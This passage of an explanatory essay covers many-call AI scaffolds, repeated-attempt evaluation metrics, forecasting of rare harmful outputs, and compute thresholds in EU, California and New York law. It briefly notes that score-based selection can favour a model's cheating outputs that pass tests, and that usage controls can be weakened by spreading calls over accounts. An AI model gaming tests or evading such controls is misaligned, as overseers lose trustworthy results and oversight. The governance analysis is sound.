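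A developer can often restore the missing safety by separating proposals from actions. Twenty calls can each draft an email or a form, a selector can pick one, and a person can approve it before the scaffold sends anything. In an agent loop, the scaffold can run reversible commands freely and pause before those that send, publish, pay or delete. This works less well when the agent has to act on a live site to learn what to do next, because a copy of the site may respond differently and every attempt on the real one has real effects. Many cheap attempts are then much harder to justify, and the success rate of a single attempt matters more than coverage.

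## Testing and regulating systems made of many calls

A developer who releases a model does not know what scaffolds customers will build around it or how much they will spend. Suppose a model breaks into a test network in 2% of its attempts. In a safety test with five independent attempts, all five would fail 90% of the time, but an attacker who made 200 attempts would break in at least once 98% of the time. The attacker would not need a selector, because the network's response would show which attempt worked.

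In the UK AI Security Institute's data on short hacking challenges, McFadyen and colleagues found that all ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens per run. If a test stops while scores are still rising, its result is only a lower limit on the model's ability. Changing the scaffold can affect the score as much as raising the token budget, as the 28-point swing on GAIA showed.

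McFadyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators report how ability changes with spending. Results at high budgets show what a well-funded group could do, and results at low budgets show what almost anyone could do. Evaluators should also state the protocol, including how many answers the model may submit, whether it is told if they are right, and whether the budget goes into one long run or several short ones. To track progress, they should compare old and new models under the same protocol and over the same wide range of budgets. The results may still understate ability, since the institute used one simple scaffold and a more elaborate one might do better.

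The EU already has a Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments that developers can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories must test models with methods that match both the abilities of likely misusers and the expected use, for example by adjusting the computation, scaffold and tools. In 2025, some developers' reports described flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests, or gave the success rate over five attempts in tests on chemical and biological weapons.

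### One success or no failures

Coverage, which requires only one success in k attempts, suits tests of dangerous abilities because an attacker often needs to succeed only once. A company whose agent handles refunds needs it to succeed every time, so the relevant measure is the share of tasks on which all k attempts succeed. Researchers often write coverage as pass@k and this stricter measure as pass^k. If each attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability p, pass^k for that task is p^k.

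| Success in one attempt | At least one of ten succeeds | All ten succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 35% |
| 99% | over 99.9% | 90% |

When a model attempts each task twice, the share of tasks it solves at least once (coverage) and the share it solves both times (consistency) always add up to twice its average success rate. For a given average, the more a second attempt adds to coverage, the less consistent the model is. A model that averages 65% would succeed twice on 42% of tasks if its chance were the same on every task, and on 65% if it always solved the same ones.

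McFadyen and colleagues distinguish *reach*, the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two of five runs, from *reliability*, how often it solves those tasks. Newer models had greater reach on all six benchmarks analyzed and greater reliability on five. They were therefore gaining new abilities as well as using existing ones more consistently.

### Rare failures

Safety over a long period is also a matter of succeeding every time. The coverage formula applies to harm as well. If each call has an independent chance q of doing something harmful, the chance of at least one harmful act in n calls is

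1 − (1 − q)^n

If a failure has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring per call, the chance of at least one failure is 63% over a million calls and 95% over three million, about the number of responses in MAKER's run. A test of 10,000 calls would have only a 1% chance of producing the failure. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI while people are using it, lists a limit of 4,000 requests per minute for one of Anthropic's higher account tiers. At that rate, a single account could make a million short calls in just over four hours.

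A design that replaces one call to a strong model with eighty calls to a weak one has eighty times as many chances to cause harm. Each call to the weak model must be about eighty times less likely to cause harm than the strong model's call for the design to be equally safe per task, unless something catches the harmful outputs.

Filtering lowers the risk, but searching for high scores can raise it. Suppose one output in a million is harmful, and a scaffold makes 100 attempts at each of 10,000 tasks, a million calls in total, then returns one attempt per task.

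| How the scaffold chooses | Chance that it ever returns a harmful output |
|---|---|
| At random | 1% |
| At random, after a filter removes 99% of harmful outputs | 0.01% |
| Highest score, if harmful outputs score highest | 63% |
| Highest score, after the same filter | 1% |

The search in the third row finds every harmful output, and in the fourth row it cancels the filter's entire benefit. This happens when whatever makes an output harmful also earns it a high score, as with a cheat that passes the tests. If harmful outputs score badly, choosing the highest score works as a second filter. If the scaffold cannot discard attempts, because each one acts on real accounts while it runs, the chance of harm is 63% in every row.

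#### Predicting failures that a test has not seen

In practice, the chance of harm differs greatly from one request to another. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that one response to a given query shows the unwanted behaviour its *elicitation probability*. If a model answers n queries once each, and their elicitation probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, then

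chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

A few of the worst queries often account for much of the risk, and a small test may miss them. But the test can show how quickly the worst case gets worse as the number of queries grows. Jones and colleagues found that the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability, the chance that a query produces the harmful output, roughly follows a power law in the number of queries. Their method fits this trend to the ten worst queries in the test. Suppose the highest probability is 1 in 10^8 among 100 queries and 1 in 10^4 among 1,000. The exponent halves with each tenfold increase in queries, so the forecast is 1 in 10^2 for 10,000 queries and 1 in 10 for 100,000.

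To measure such small chances with little computation, they mostly calculated how likely the model was to write one specific harmful answer, using the probability it gave each word. They tested the method on Claude models from 2024, with requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. When they used 1,000 queries to forecast the chance of at least one failure, the forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of about 20, compared with about 300 for a simpler statistical model.

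Jones and colleagues also used the forecasts to decide whether to generate attack prompts with a cheap model or a stronger one that cost 10 to 100 times as much. They chose the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that won more often. When one option's best prompt worked more than 100 times as well as the other's, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

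The method assumes that the test queries are of the same kind as the real ones. An attacker who adapts to the model can make this assumption false. It can also fail in an agent loop, because each prompt contains the results of earlier steps, so testers would need to take their queries from recorded runs of the same scaffold. Models judged safe individually may also be unsafe in combination.

### Training computation as a legal threshold

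Legislators need a way to decide which models to regulate. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) explains that AI-specific thresholds have mostly been based on the amount of computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The report calls thresholds in general imperfect because they set a sharp cutoff for risks that mostly vary continuously.

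Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argued that spending on *inference*, the computation for running a trained model, could break this approach. He suggested a rule of thumb in which each tenfold increase in inference is worth 0.7 of a tenfold increase in training. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual inference might then perform like one trained with almost 10^27. Its training compute would be below every major threshold, even though it performed like a model above all of them. Someone who wanted help with only a few dangerous tasks could afford that much extra inference, even if no company could offer it to all its customers.

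Ord noted that including inference in the threshold would be difficult because the law would then depend on how people use a model as well as on what the model is. He also acknowledged that many techniques reach a plateau where extra inference stops helping, although developers were quickly finding ways to use more inference before reaching it. Ord (2025) repeated the argument in milder terms that October in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*. He wrote that inference now "complicates" the thresholds, but that governments need not abandon them because the most capable models will probably still be those with large training runs.

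In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) tested the argument on public benchmark results. Models with more training computation scored higher at every inference budget, and returns diminished in every period since 2024. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that matching a model with ten times the training took about 25 times the inference, but the token counts in the main example, 1.6 million and 111,300, imply a factor of only about 14.

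An exchange rate of 25 to 10 almost exactly matches Ord's rule of thumb, but Ord and Ruiloba Portilla disagree about how far it holds. Ord's example requires the trade to keep working across a thousandfold difference in training. Ruiloba Portilla's data show plateaus that would probably stop it earlier, though the budget at which scores peaked generally rose over time. The analysis also leaves out repeated sampling with filtering, the form of inference that matters most for many-call designs. The GPT-5.4 nano experiment suggests that repeated sampling plateaus too, since coverage hardly rose between eight and sixteen runs.

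### What the laws cover

Under the EU AI Act, developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" have extra duties. Under *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model is powerful enough to qualify if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. Running a model trained with half that amount adds nothing to the total, even if a thousand agents use it. According to Ord, calls that produce training data for a new model do count toward that model's total. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities or impact, so it could act if scaffolds made a small model dangerous.

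As Ansari notes, the Act's threshold does not account for inference, but the Code of Practice does address it. In the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), signatories recognise that the chapter applies to models with systemic risk and not to AI systems, but that risk assessment should consider the foreseeable system architecture, the surrounding software and the computing resources available at inference. The developer's assessment therefore covers a scaffold around a regulated model, but not the same scaffold around a model below the threshold unless the Commission designates that model. The rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gave August 2026 as the start of enforcement.

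California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a training threshold of 10^26 FLOP and a revenue test for companies. Ord notes that regulators could replace the training threshold with a capability test under the EU Act but not under SB 53 as passed. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

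Suppose a start-up builds an agent from thousands of calls to another company's small model. If neither company has trained a model using more than 10^26 FLOP, neither meets California's threshold, however capable the agent is. The start-up's revenue would also be too low to meet New York's test.

Ord suggests a second, lower threshold of perhaps 10^24 FLOP for models trained to use large amounts of inference. This would cover more systems that make many calls but lose some of the simplicity that makes a single number useful. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends counting inference in any measure of performance. It also points out that a small model can gain abilities from a larger one through *distillation*, which is training on the larger model's outputs.

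### Controls at the point of use

Regulators could instead attach rules to the calls themselves. Ansari rates twenty measures by whether the technology behind them exists:

| Readiness | Measures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| In commercial use | 15 | Token counts, account identity, output filters, rate limits, permissions for agents' actions, suspending access |
| Two to three years | 2 | Proof from secure hardware of what ran; logs that classify the type of work |
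| Five to ten years | 2 | Cryptographic proof that a stated model produced an answer; a hardware certificate for each output |
| Speculative | 1 | Energy use per request as a signal for regulators |

"In commercial use" means that at least one major provider runs the underlying technology, but a regulator may not be able to rely on it. For example, providers count tokens for billing, but nobody outside the company checks the counts. The same measure can also differ between companies. Anthropic can show customers a model's reasoning, while OpenAI shows only summaries, so one rule about monitoring reasoning would not fit both.

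Ansari also rated each measure against users, developers, companies that run models and people who retrain them, each at three levels of resources. Thirteen of the twenty measures are adequate against a user with few resources, but only three against a user with the resources of a state. None is adequate if a state runs the model, because almost all depend on an honest operator. The ratings are one person's judgements. A second rater checked seven of the readiness ratings, agreed on five and was one step more cautious on the other two.

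The most relevant measures for many-call designs are token counts, which show how much repetition a customer buys, and rate limits, which restrict it. A customer can weaken both by spreading calls over several accounts or providers, and neither applies when someone runs a downloaded model on their own machine. Anyone who repeated Wang and colleagues' experiment with a hundred Qwen agents on rented chips would deal with only one outside company, the chip provider, whose bills would show hours of chip use, not calls. Ansari falls back on governing the chips in such cases.
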